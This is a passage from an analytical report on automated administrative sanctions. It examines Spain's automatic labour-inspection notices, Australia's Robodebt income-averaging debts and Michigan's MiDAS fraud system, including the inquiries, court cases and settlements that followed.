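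A flag from the tool does not establish that a firm has broken a rule. A bar that reports high sales and very few working hours may be hiding staff, or it may sell expensive wine. An inspector has to find out which, and Spanish law gives inspectors wide powers to do so, including to examine a firm's records and computer programs and take copies. Any resulting notice has to set out the facts that the inspector established, and the employer can contest them before another authority decides. Díaz Rodríguez sums up the traditional division of labour as the Treasury working in the office and the inspectorate in the street. Unregistered workers do not appear in the Treasury's data, so inspectors have to look for them in person.

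This is a better safeguard than asking an official to approve a score, because the visit can produce evidence that the software never had. It is weaker when the inspector doesn't visit. Spanish law also lets inspectors base a case on data that public bodies already hold, which may include the faulty record that produced the flag. According to ELA, INTEGRA can also draft a possible infringement report and propose a penalty, so the inspector may receive a recommendation at the end of the inspection as well as at the beginning.

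A mistaken flag normally puts a firm through the time and worry of an inspection, which is much less serious than a mistaken fine. But it is harder to contest. An employer can object to the notice that follows an inspection, but the penalty procedure has no step for challenging the choice of whom to inspect. The tool could therefore keep wrongly singling out one kind of business even if inspectors reached the right conclusion about every firm. It could also keep missing the worst offenders, since firms don't complain about not being inspected.

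The publication rules may not cover the anti-fraud tool either. The electronic office has to describe automated administrative actions, and the tool probably falls outside that definition because staff design the searches and inspectors act on the results. If so, the inspectorate must explain publicly how it compares two dates, but not how it selects firms to inspect. A 2022 equality law is more relevant because it directs public authorities to promote transparency and reduce bias in the algorithms they use for decisions, but Cerrillo-i-Martínez finds it too general to give them much guidance.

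### The government's case for automatic notices

The government argues that late registrations harm workers and disrupt the management of social security, and that data analysis can find far more of them than inspectors have time to punish. The decree's preamble maintains that some of these breaches can be established without an official, that the facts are generally undisputed, and that employers keep all their legal guarantees. The government also argues that an inspector is available when legal judgement is needed, and that automation reduces paperwork for both the authorities and employers.

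Automatic notices also benefit workers by freeing inspectors to look into problems such as unpaid overtime and unsafe building sites. Complaints and tip-offs to the inspectorate rose by 43 per cent between 2021 and 2024, according to the strategic plan. ELA adds that employers comply more readily once they realise that the authorities routinely detect the breaches these notices cover.

This is a strong case for using software to find late registrations. It less clearly justifies removing the inspector who read the notices in the pilot, because the pilot had already automated the search and the drafting. Removing the inspector would save only the time needed to check a finished notice, and ELA does not say how long that took.

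### Whether software can presume fault

The main legal objection is based on Article 28 of the same Law 40/2015, which allows an authority to impose an administrative penalty only on a person or organisation responsible through intent or negligence. Proof that a registration was late does not establish either, because the record could look identical whether the employer forgot to register the worker or tried to do so in time and found the official website out of order.

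Díaz Rodríguez argues that fault depends on the circumstances of each case, so a program that only compares data cannot assess it. In his view, the Spanish procedure starts by presuming fault, even when the data seem to point strongly to it. He adds that the German rule on discretion would not permit the procedure.

A defender of the decree could reply that the employer can mention the broken website in an objection, and that an inspector will then consider it. Díaz Rodríguez accepts that the procedure allows this, and concedes that human inspectors spend little time on fault when the facts look plain. But he argues that considering fault only briefly is different from a procedure in which nobody can consider it until the employer objects.

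The difference may be small for an employer with a valid excuse and a competent accountant, because both versions leave the employer to supply the explanation. It matters more to a small business that misses the message or does not know that a website failure counts as a defence. In the pilot, an inspector who knew that the website had been down that day could have stopped the whole batch. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted a comparable arrangement for traffic fines, but Spanish courts would have to apply Spain's own rule on fault.

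Díaz Rodríguez suggests that legislators could change the offence by relaxing the requirement of fault where the facts are overwhelmingly objective. The law might state, for example, that nothing excuses letting somebody work before registering them, now that employers can do it online. Simple software could then apply the rule. Some Spanish lawyers have long favoured a weaker fault requirement for administrative penalties; José Garberí Llobregat argued in 1989 that assessing fault in detail was incompatible with the speed that administration requires. Under such a rule, the employer with the broken website would have to pay, but parliament would have chosen that openly instead of leaving it to follow from the design of a program.

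The other possibility is more capable software that weighs the excuses itself. Díaz Rodríguez takes this seriously, but thinks the first question to settle is whether such a system could work without human supervision. Spanish scholars disagree more broadly about automating discretion. According to Cerrillo-i-Martínez, Juli Ponce wants to reserve some decisions for humans and prohibit the use of artificial intelligence in exercising discretionary powers, while Alejandro Huergo Lora sees no obstacle to using algorithmic predictions as one factor among others. Cerrillo-i-Martínez thinks no single answer fits every case in which a machine could decide as well as a person. The region of Aragon has ruled out automated action in its own administration wherever subjective criteria apply.

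### What an automatic notice proves

Facts that a labour inspector has verified and recorded in a notice carry a presumption of certainty, so the authority treats them as true unless the employer disproves them. The presumption makes sense if the inspector saw, for example, an unregistered waiter carrying plates. It is uncertain whether an automatic notice deserves the same weight.

The 2021 decree requires the notice to record the "facts verified" by the administrative action. Díaz Rodríguez considers this a drafting error, because software verifies data and infers facts from them. Nobody visits the firm or questions anyone. He finds the decree unclear on whether the law presumes the data or the inferred facts to be true. The statute it implements is more careful, referring to facts that the inspector has established for ordinary notices and to the facts that constitute the infringement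 for automated ones. In the underlying procedural rules, BOE (1998), the heading of the article on evidential value likewise refers to notices by the inspectorate's officials. These differences support the view that an automatic notice should carry less weight, but do not prove it.

This matters more when the software has to infer more from the data to find an offence. If an employer reports on Tuesday that a waiter started work on Monday, very little inference is needed to conclude that the report was late. To detect improper use of a contribution discount, the software may have to work out whether a particular worker or contract qualified, and an incomplete record could make a lawful discount look like a breach. If the presumption applied there too, the employer would have to disprove a conclusion that no official had reached.

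### The effect of the 40 per cent discount

An employer who pays within the 15 days gets 40 per cent off, but also acknowledges responsibility and gives up any objection or administrative appeal. The decree offers the same discount for ordinary notices where the only penalty is a fine, and Spanish administrative law has a general scheme of reductions for early payment. But paying is easier with an automatic notice, because it comes with a payment form that already includes the discount. With an ordinary notice, the employer has to tell the authority in writing that it intends to pay, then wait for the payment documents.

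A little arithmetic shows how this could discourage a valid objection. Let F be the fine, c the cost of objecting in time and fees, and p the chance that an objection will get the fine cancelled. Paying at once costs 0.6F. Objecting costs c whatever happens, plus the full fine if it fails, which makes c + (1 − p)F on average. An employer who cares only about money should therefore object only if

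p > 0.4 + c/F.

If the fine is 1,000 euros and objecting costs 100 euros, the employer needs a better than even chance of winning for an objection to make financial sense. If the fine is 200 euros and objecting costs 150 euros, even an employer who is certain to win would do better to pay, because paying costs only 120 euros. The incentive to pay is therefore strongest for small fines, where employers are least likely to seek advice.

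The government presents the discount as a benefit to both sides. It does benefit an employer who registered a worker late and has no excuse, and nobody has to accept it. But it weakens one argument the inspectorate could make for automation, that the infringements are uncontroversial if most employers pay without objecting. Some would pay because a good defence costs more than the reduced fine. A more reliable test would be for inspectors to re-examine a random sample of paid notices, with a refund for anyone who should never have received one.

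## Robodebt in Australia, where debts were raised without a human check

Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme Australians call Robodebt, the Australian government used software to infer how much people on benefits had earned in each fortnight, sometimes as far back as 2010, and demanded money from them based on the result. The government had no record of these fortnightly earnings, whereas Spain's late-registration notices require very little inference because the database holds both dates. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved compensation for the victims, put the total at no less than A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

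### From a tax record to a debt

Two departments were involved. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, and devised the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. Much of what is known about their conduct comes from a royal commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, which reported in July 2023. According to its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, a debt came about as follows:

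1. Human Services obtained from the tax office the earnings that employers had reported for each person. Software compared them with the income the person had declared while on benefits.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the tax figure, software spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer had given. For a full year, that meant 26 fortnights.
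4. Software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight using the averaged income. Any excess became a debt.
5. The department collected the debt from current benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, or sent in debt collectors.

An invented case shows the effect of averaging. A hotel worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She claims benefits only while out of work, and correctly declares no income for those fortnights. The tax office has only her annual income, A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and, under simplified rules, falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150.

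| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on her actual income | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None | A$75 |

Although she owes nothing, the software would calculate that she had been overpaid (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A$425 in each fortnight on benefits. Over 13 fortnights, the debt would be A$5,525. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the total to A$6,077.50.

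Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. For others, it can also err in their favour. Suppose a man stays on benefits all year and fails to declare A$300 in each of 13 fortnights. Under the same rule, he has received A$75 too much each time, or A$975 in all. His averaged income is A$150 a fortnight, which is at the threshold, so the software would calculate no debt.

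### The check that officers used to make

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but it treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person. If that did not resolve the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. Officers sometimes used averaging too, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person had agreed that it matched their real earnings. Payroll records would have closed the hotel worker's case by showing 13 fortnights without pay.

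At step 2 of a sanction, establishing the facts, Robodebt replaced the officer's work with an assumption about income that the recipient had to disprove. The 10 per cent penalty rested on a second assumption, that a person with a debt must have failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the legal grounds for charging the penalty. Robodebt therefore presumed fault, as Díaz Rodríguez says the Spanish notices do, and also presumed the income itself.

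Disproving the assumption was often difficult. People needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses, or through online accounts they no longer checked. It deliberately left a telephone number off its letters to force people to respond online. The Dutch traffic-fine agency's letters also lacked a number in its early years. Debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt.

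The department had reason to expect that many people would not respond, because only about 40 per cent had made contact in its 2015 pilots. By its own figures, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system by 27 January 2017, had debts based on averaging. Some of them had replied and correctly confirmed the tax figure for the year, but nobody had warned them that the department would then average it.

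The system also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Human Services launched it nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on users. The department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, whereas its officers had previously reviewed 20,000 files a year.

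By January 2017, many media outlets were reporting on people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. A young man's suicide was also reported. Beach later noted many documented deaths connected with the scheme. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had just finished maternity leave when Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She told a reporter that she could not then afford medical care for her daughter, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

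### The legal advice and the bodies that could have stopped the scheme

Averaging was unlawful as well as inaccurate. The Social Security Act 1991 based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people received help when they needed it. Lawyers at Social Services pointed this out in late 2014, when Human Services first proposed averaging, and advised that it might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, Human Services officials told ministers that Social Services thought the law needed to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the legal changes.

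The version that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging. Its drafters wrote that the scheme needed no legislation and, falsely, that it would not change how the government assessed income. But they still planned 866,857 reviews, and the Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped. To make the scheme lawful, parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis of people's benefits, which would certainly have met opposition. The drafters avoided a debate in parliament by leaving out averaging, which needed a new law.

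The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, was one of several bodies that could have held the departments to account once the scheme was running. It set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. Human Services complied with the ruling in each case but kept using averaging in others. It disagreed with the rulings but did not refer them to Social Services for a possible appeal, even though the arrangements between the departments required it to. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

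Robodebt shows a limit to Bovens and Zouridis's hope that one judgment can expose a designer's mistake. The tribunal found the mistake more than once, and Australian law required the head of Social Services to have due regard to the tribunal's relevant decisions when applying policy. But an order to correct one person's debt did not compel the department to rewrite the software, and somebody else with an identical debt still had to bring a new case.

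The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was better placed to examine the whole system and opened an investigation in early 2017. Social Services then obtained new advice from an in-house lawyer, who thought averaging acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials supplied the 2014 opinion and said that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the proposal had always let people correct the data. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts on the information available, and ministers cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

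The Ombudsman asked a good question but did not pursue it after officials gave a false answer. The Royal Commission blamed those officials for the deception, but also found their explanation unconvincing on its face. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in a draft that the practice was not permissible. The department left the advice in draft and did not act on it.

### Amato and the class action

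Two recipients forced a change by going to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the government's lawyers advised in March that there was no statutory basis for treating averaged income as real income. Human Services recalculated the debt to zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But it also sought the opinion of the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September that averaged data could support a debt only if further evidence showed that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the periods the employer had declared.

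On 19 November 2019, the responsible minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based only on averaged income data. Recipients began a class action the same day. Shortly afterwards, the government settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The Solicitor-General later advised that the government was bound to lose on one of the class action claims, unjust enrichment. In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money it had collected and cancel the unpaid debts. It settled the class action on the day the trial was due to begin, and in June 2021 the court approved a further payment of about A$112 million.

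The inquiry made public many documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used them in 2024 to seek an appeal against the settlement. They wanted to sue for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew their conduct was unlawful and harmful, or were recklessly indifferent to both possibilities. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Attorney-General Rowland said in the announcement, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, that the sum reflected the harm to vulnerable Australians.

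Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. With legal and administrative costs, it comes to as much as A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million. How much people receive depends on what happened to their debt:

- People who lost money to an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving anything further.
- People who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss.
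- Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more. Compensation for psychiatric illness is capped at A$50,000.
- People close to somebody whose death the debt materially contributed to can claim for their own psychiatric illness.
- People who received a letter, but whose debt rested on income details they then supplied, receive nothing.

Some members of the last group objected to their exclusion because they too had gone through the stress of responding, but the judge considered it fair. About 125,000 people have registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. In September 2026 parliament passed a law to protect the payments from tax and income tests, so that compensation for a false debt would not reduce a person's later benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The court expected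 the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028.

Because the government settled, no court has tried the misfeasance claim. Beach thought that holding the government liable for its officials' conduct would have been "smooth sailing", but that proving what each official knew would have been harder. The government, and so the taxpayer, pays the compensation. The order of events also mattered, as the victims obtained A$112 million before the inquiry made the officials explain themselves and more than four times as much afterwards.

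### Officials and ministers

The Royal Commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing later proceedings. The investigations that followed were over by March 2026, and the government released the chapter.

The broadest inquiry concerned the public service's code of conduct. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* reports that independent reviewers examined 16 people. They found that 12 had breached the code, according to Austaxpolicy's *Australian Public Service Commissioner releases Robodebt Code of Conduct Inquiry report*. Four who still worked in the public service received sanctions ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. Others had resigned or retired and could not be sanctioned.

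Two former heads of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, were among the 12. Parliament amended the law in August 2024 to make clear that the inquiry could cover former agency heads. ACOSS, the national body for community services, put their combined total at 25 breaches and noted that the commissioner could not punish them. They have to disclose the findings only if they seek government work.

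In April 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) decided not to investigate any of the six people referred to it over Robodebt. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the NACC found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and recommended that somebody else reconsider the decision. The NACC appointed Geoffrey Nettle, who decided in February 2025 that it should investigate all six. The investigators heard 39 witnesses in private over 35 days.

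The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared Morrison, Campbell and two other officials, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, of corrupt conduct.

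The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It needed only to be reasonably satisfied of the facts on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions and statements from its investigation are also inadmissible in a criminal trial. According to the AFP's *Update on Robodebt allegations*, the federal police closed a separate investigation into whether a witness had lied to the Royal Commission, because they lacked admissible evidence of intent.

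Both corruption findings are about officials deceiving other officials. The NACC was asked about particular events and did not re-examine the scheme as a whole. Nobody has received a corruption finding for designing a process that made recipients disprove a guess about their income, although that process harmed them more directly than the Cabinet papers did.

The Royal Commission found that Morrison, as a minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He knew that the proposal involved averaging and that Social Services had advised it needed new legislation, but he did not ask why the later document contradicted this advice. According to the NACC, shortcomings in the departments explained his failure to notice that the advice was misleading. Morrison welcomed this finding and said that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, according to AAP's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt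 victim's despair*. The Royal Commission also found that Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in 2016, had abused his power by releasing information about recipients to the media to discourage criticism.

The Greens complain in *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (2026) that no minister has been held accountable. By Bovens's definition this is slightly overstated, at least for Morrison, because he had to answer questions at a public inquiry that then judged his conduct. But the inquiry could not punish him, and the body it referred him to found no corruption.

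### Whether automation or the rule caused the harm

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission also criticised the software as extremely rigid because it could only apply fixed rules to whatever data it received. On this view, an officer reading the hotel worker's file could have seen that something was wrong.

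Others blame people. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, compares the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee, and argues that the failure lay in the judgement of those who assigned it. The Australian Academy of the Humanities likewise points to decisions about who should bear the burden, not simply to automation.

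The scheme's first version, which Human Services ran manually in 2015 before the online system existed, is good evidence for this second view. Staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the person did not respond. Those debts were unlawful even though an employee was involved. An officer who must apply an unlawful rule, and who doesn't ask the employer for payroll records, will reach the same A$5,525 as the software.

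Automation could also have been lawful. If employers had reported pay for each fortnight, software could have compared it with the income people had declared for the same fortnight, without averaging. It would still have made mistakes, such as failing to match an employer's name, but the hotel worker would not have received a debt. The averaging rule therefore explains why the debts were wrong, while automation does more to explain why there were so many. Officers who had to contact every person and employer could not have handled 20,000 cases a week.

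But the two causes are hard to separate, because averaging made the automation possible. The tax office held annual totals, and staff had to ask employers for anything more precise. A February 2015 document for ministers linked averaging with the online process that would allow 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion, according to a Royal Commission finding quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission. With a lawful method, the department would have needed far more officers or far fewer cases, and would have saved less. It had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff anyway, because the online system worked so badly.

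The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations to address both causes. For automation, it proposed a consistent legal framework, published business rules and a body to audit automated decisions, and the government has taken up the idea in its reform plans. For the unlawful rule, it proposed that ministers receive any legal advice on whether a policy needs new legislation together with the policy proposal. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes. The NACC reports that the government has since implemented the changes to the budget process. If those changes had applied in March 2015, Cabinet would have received the 2014 legal advice before the department sent any letters.

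## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the lawsuits against the state, its officials and its suppliers

Almost two years before Robodebt began, the US state of Michigan started using software that averaged people's incomes in a similar way and also accused them of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency let it handle many cases from first suspicion to final demand without an employee reading them. The people it accused sued the state, individual officials and the firms that had worked on the system, in lawsuits that tested who is liable under American law for an automated sanction.

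### How MiDAS found fraud

Judge Alice Batchelder describes the process in her partial dissent from *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. A case typically began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS found a mismatch between a person's benefits and wages. The wage data were quarterly, so the software averaged them over 13 weeks. As with Robodebt, someone who drew benefits in January and started a new job in March could appear to have been earning while on benefits.

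The software then sent her a questionnaire, by post or through her online account with the agency. It did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether she had intentionally provided false information, but the software ignored the answer "no". A second question asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits, and her choice among eight answers determined the result.

| Response to the second question | Result |
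|---|---|
| She needed the money, or somebody else had filed or reported for her | Fraud |
| She had misunderstood the reporting rules or made a similar mistake | Repayment, but no finding of fraud |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |
| No reply within 10 days | Fraud |

"Other" was the only answer on the list that suited a person who had met the conditions for benefits. The 10 days included postage time in both directions. MiDAS also searched records from the previous six years, so many people received the questionnaire long after they had stopped claiming, often at an old address or in an account they no longer opened. The US Department of Labor found that most of the automatic fraud findings resulted from a failure to reply. Unlike Robodebt, which treated a failure to reply as confirmation of a person's income, MiDAS treated it as proof of intent to deceive.

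Anyone found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest of 1 per cent a month. Most states charged a penalty of 10 to 15 per cent. Batchelder calculates that someone who had received $400 in benefits four years earlier would owe $3,232, made up of the $400, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest. If the person did not protest within 30 days, the finding became final, and the agency could then take their tax refunds and part of their wages. State auditors found that more than 90 per cent of calls to the telephone number on the letters went unanswered. Patti Jo Cahoo discovered a debt of $34,475 on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy.

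The state fund that received the penalties grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, said staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September, the Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not make fraud findings. She replied that no rule prohibited this. In November, the department formally found that the agency had broken federal law.

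### What the state's review found

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a partial review that became public in December 2016. The review covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). Some court opinions credit the review to Michigan's Auditor General, but SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* attributes it to the agency itself.

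The agency finished reviewing the remaining cases in August 2017. Its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, announced the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Investigator, after the computer had opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |

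The final error rate for fully automated findings was therefore 85 per cent, not 93. If the 40,195 cases include the first batch, the agency must have reversed about 75 per cent of the others. The table leaves out 4,955 cases that had already gone through an appeal.

In most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the accusation depended on averaged wages. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, attributes to averaging 72 per cent of the reversals made by then among cases with staff involvement. The Department of Labor no longer accepted averaging as evidence, so the agency dropped these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of these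 people may have worked while claiming, but the agency had accused them of fraud and charged the fourfold penalty without adequate evidence.

The two groups of cases in the table were probably different to begin with, so investigators may not be the reason the error rate was roughly half as high in the cases they handled. Most of the automatic findings concerned people who had not replied. In the other group, staff had been in contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The facts those claimants supplied may have made the findings more accurate, whoever made the decision. The agency's reviewers may also have been more willing to overturn a computer's finding than a colleague's. The figures leave out anyone an investigator cleared at the time, so they don't show how many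 false accusations the staff prevented. A fair test would have sent a random sample of the unanswered questionnaires to investigators.

Involving staff was not enough to prevent errors. The agency reversed roughly 9,900 findings that an investigator had handled, many of them because of averaged wages. As in the manual version of Robodebt, an employee who accepted the averaging rule could make the same mistake as the software.

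### Bauserman and the claim against the state

The first federal lawsuit, filed in April 2015, sought to stop the practice. In January 2017, a judge approved an agreement to halt collection until staff had reviewed each case (Associated Press, 2017). A settlement the following month committed the agency to keeping the changes it had made since August 2015.

Grant Bauserman also wanted damages. He had claimed benefits from September 2013 to March 2014, and in December 2014 the agency told him he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits, and it later returned his money. By then he had started a class action in the Michigan courts, arguing that the agency had violated the state constitution by taking people's property without due process, meaning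 fair notice and a chance to be heard.

The agency argued that the claims were too late and that people could already use the appeals in the unemployment law. Claimants had to act within six months of the harm. An appeal court counted from the date of the agency's notices, which made the claims too late and ended the case. The Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019, ruling that the harm occurred when the agency first took a claimant's property. Bauserman and a second claimant, Teddy Broe, were therefore in time, but a third, Karl Williams, was not.

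In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. They reasoned that a right without a remedy is not really a right. They found that unemployment appeals were not an adequate remedy, because the appeals dealt with a person's entitlement to benefits and not with the harm done by the process. Two of the dissenters replied that only the legislature may create a claim for damages. The third objected to the majority's new test and would have refused damages under the old one.

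The court had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. But the state now faced a trial over damages and agreed to a $20 million settlement less than three months later.

### Cahoo and the claims against officials and suppliers

Cahoo and four others sued in federal court in 2017. They relied on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people claim damages from those who violate their constitutional rights while acting under state authority. They named 19 agency employees and three companies, and argued that each had helped deprive them of property without due process. Most of the employees were out of the case by 2021. The court also refused to let it proceed as a class action, because whether each person had received proper notice depended on individual facts. These were the main remaining defendants:

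| Defendant | Role | Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharon Moffett-Massey | Agency director from April 2014; had the final say on forms | Qualified immunity | Won on appeal, 2023 |
| Stephen Geskey | Head of the policy group, which reviewed forms | Qualified immunity | Won on appeal, 2023 |
| Shemin Blundell, Doris Mitchell, Debra Singleton | Managed collection or bankruptcy work | Did not cause the harm; qualified immunity | Dismissed, 2021 |
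| SAS Institute | Software company | Had no part in the plaintiffs' cases | Dismissed, 2020 |
| CSG Government Solutions | Managed the project and drafted the specification | Did not control the agency's decisions | Settled, 2024 |
| FAST Enterprises | Built and configured MiDAS | Followed the agency's instructions | Settled, 2024 |

Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit denied the Michigan officials this protection. The plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS had cut off benefits and seized property without a prior hearing, and the court held that any reasonable official would have known this was unlawful.

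But the evidence later showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had taken their money months or years after sending the notices, and in theory they could have appealed in the meantime. In 2023, two of the three judges held that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that such notices and appeals were inadequate. Batchelder disagreed. In her view, the harm occurred when the agency issued the fraud finding, and a jury should decide whether the questionnaire had given fair warning. Dating the harm from the seizure had helped Bauserman by bringing his claim within the deadline, but it hurt Cahoo because the unread letters then counted as advance notice.

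Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton, in the majority, wrote that it makes no sense to let a computer program make fraud findings that require judging a person's intent. But he would have reached the same result if employees had carried out every step. The majority also stood by the 2019 ruling, so an official who lets software stop current benefits without a hearing still risks having to pay. However, it left open whether the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional, so officials who use similar forms in future could again argue that no case had clearly forbidden them.

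The case also illustrates Bovens's problem of many hands. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes what each official did. Moffett-Massey became director six months after the launch. Geskey, a lawyer, testified that he had advised against the rules that produced fraud findings, but it is unclear whether he told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. Singleton led the unit that collected the debts but had no power to stop collection. Clay Tierney, who had led the MiDAS project, was no longer a defendant.

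The court found that neither SAS, one of the suppliers, nor its software had been involved in the plaintiffs' injuries, according to BSP (2020), the law firm that represented SAS. Two other suppliers, CSG and FAST, were much more involved. CSG drafted a specification that required the system to decide every type of issue without staff. It also recommended averaging earnings where neither the employer nor the claimant provided good information. But it did advise the agency to make clear that the questionnaire concerned fraud, and the agency ignored this advice. FAST configured almost all of MiDAS and produced the templates for its letters.

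Both companies argued that the agency had made the decisions. District Judge David Lawson ruled in 2021 that a jury could still hold them responsible, because it was foreseeable that the agency would follow CSG's advice and use the system FAST had built. He found FAST's argument more compelling because the company may have had very little control over policy, but FAST had also promised in its contract to deliver a system that complied with the law. Lawson rejected FAST's claim that it had acted in good faith, because that defence protects a firm that relies on the law as it stands, and Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims. Private firms also can't claim qualified immunity, so the suppliers still faced a possible trial after the officials with authority over the system had avoided one.

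That trial never took place because the suppliers settled and the plaintiffs dropped the case, as Muyskens (2024) reported in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*. No jury therefore decided whether a firm is liable for building a system that does what the agency asked for. Government Technology reported that Wanda Stokes, who oversaw the agency from 2016, refused to say whether MiDAS was faulty or the state had used it wrongly. Bridge Michigan (2021) reported that the state kept extending FAST's contract each year, including by $4.28 million in 2020.

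### Who paid, and when

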